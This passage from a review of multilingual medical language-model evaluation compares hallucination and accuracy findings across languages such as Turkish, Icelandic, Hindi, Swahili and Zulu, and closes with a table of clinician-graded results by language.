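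The matching errors also matter, especially in Italian, where F1 was only 0.10 above random guessing. If the program pairs two passages that state different facts, an answer that agrees with one will disagree with the other, even if both are true.

Closeness to English Wikipedia is not an error in itself. Most medical facts are the same everywhere, and the English articles contain more of them, so a correct answer in Turkish may include something that only the English article mentions. Articles can also be wrong or out of date. Schlicht and colleagues did not check the articles or the answers for medical accuracy, and they say that their results do not measure clinical correctness.

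English sources become a problem when medical practice differs between countries, but an answer that agrees with the local article can also be wrong. Adding a translated passage from Turkish Wikipedia to the prompt raised Llama's agreement with Turkish Wikipedia from 17 to 79. This shows that the model follows the text it receives, so it might follow an outdated passage just as closely.

### Evidence from general benchmarks

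Tests outside medicine suggest that models invent more in languages with less digital text. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) gave five models Wikipedia passages and asked questions whose answers were in the text. An automatic detector looked for words that the passage didn't support. Depending on the model, it flagged 1% to 7% of answers in English, 4% to 17% in German, 8% to 52% in Danish and 18% to 60% in Icelandic.

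The detector was trained on errors that another model had inserted, and Thoresen and Smart warn that it may raise more false alarms in languages with less data. The ranking of the languages is therefore more reliable than the percentages. Reading a passage also differs from answering a medical question from memory.

*BHRAM-IL* (Terdalkar, Bhojani and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models in Hindi, Gujarati, Marathi, Odia and English. It counted any answer in the wrong language as a hallucination, even if the answer was true. Between 16% and 47% of answers were in the wrong language, depending on the model and the instructions. The average score across all tasks was 0.23, and it rose to 0.385 when wrong-language answers were compared with a reference in the language of the answer and small spelling differences were allowed. A correct English answer may be useless to a patient who reads only Hindi,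 but it contains no invented medical content.

### Languages without a clinical count

Brief PubMed searches found no studies in which clinicians counted invented or missing content in answers to medical questions in Hindi, Bengali or Spanish, though such searches can miss studies. Roy's check of omissions in Bengali did not involve medical questions. For Brazilian Portuguese, Swahili and Zulu, the results described so far are grades or scores for answers, which can't be converted into a rate of invented claims. The Korean figures come from notes, and the Arabic figures count harmful advice and contradictions of a guideline together.

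There is also little evidence on recent models. Cao and colleagues tested three models released in June and July 2026, but only in English and Chinese. None of the clinicians' counts covers a model released later. The newest model with open-ended results in Swahili and Zulu in *HealMed* is GPT-5.4, from March 2026.

The following table lists the medical results by language. The rates are not comparable between rows, because each study counted something different.

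| Language | Task | Model | Who graded | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese and English | 36 questions on hip disease | Six models from 2026 | Two orthopaedic specialists | Hallucinations in 1.9% of answers in both languages; minor safety omissions in 7.4% (Chinese) and 3.7% (English) |
| Korean and English translations | Extracting facts from psychiatric notes | An open model | Reviewers comparing statements with the notes | Unsupported content in 30.2% (Korean) and 13.4% (English) of statements |
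| Arabic and English | 23 questions on diabetes drugs in Ramadan | ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot | Pharmacy researchers | Harmful or contradictory advice in 13.8% (Arabic) and 8.0% (English) of answers |
| Polish and English | 30 dental questions | Llama 3.3 70B | Two dentists | More harmful answers in Polish |
| Chinese and English | 150 yes-or-no health questions | 11 models from 2025 | Two bilingual clinical experts | 93.8% (Chinese) and 95.3% (English) correct |
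| Chinese and English | One question on flush volume | ChatGPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 | Two neonatologists | ChatGPT better in English, DeepSeek better in Chinese |
| Polish and English | 30 case histories | Six models | Two physicians | English lead of 0 to 6.7 points out of 24, depending on the model |
| Ten languages | 4,917 rare-disease cases | GPT-4o | A program matching disease names | Correct first diagnosis in 19.9% (English) and 16.9% to 20.6% (others) |
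| Nine languages | 400 open medical questions | Ten models | GPT-5.5 | Scores below 3 for 10.3% (English), 22.8% (Thai), 47.2% (Swahili) and 59.7% (Zulu) of answers |
| Turkish, German, Italian and Chinese | Questions based on Wikipedia | Three open models | AlignScore | Answers closer to English Wikipedia; medical accuracy not measured |
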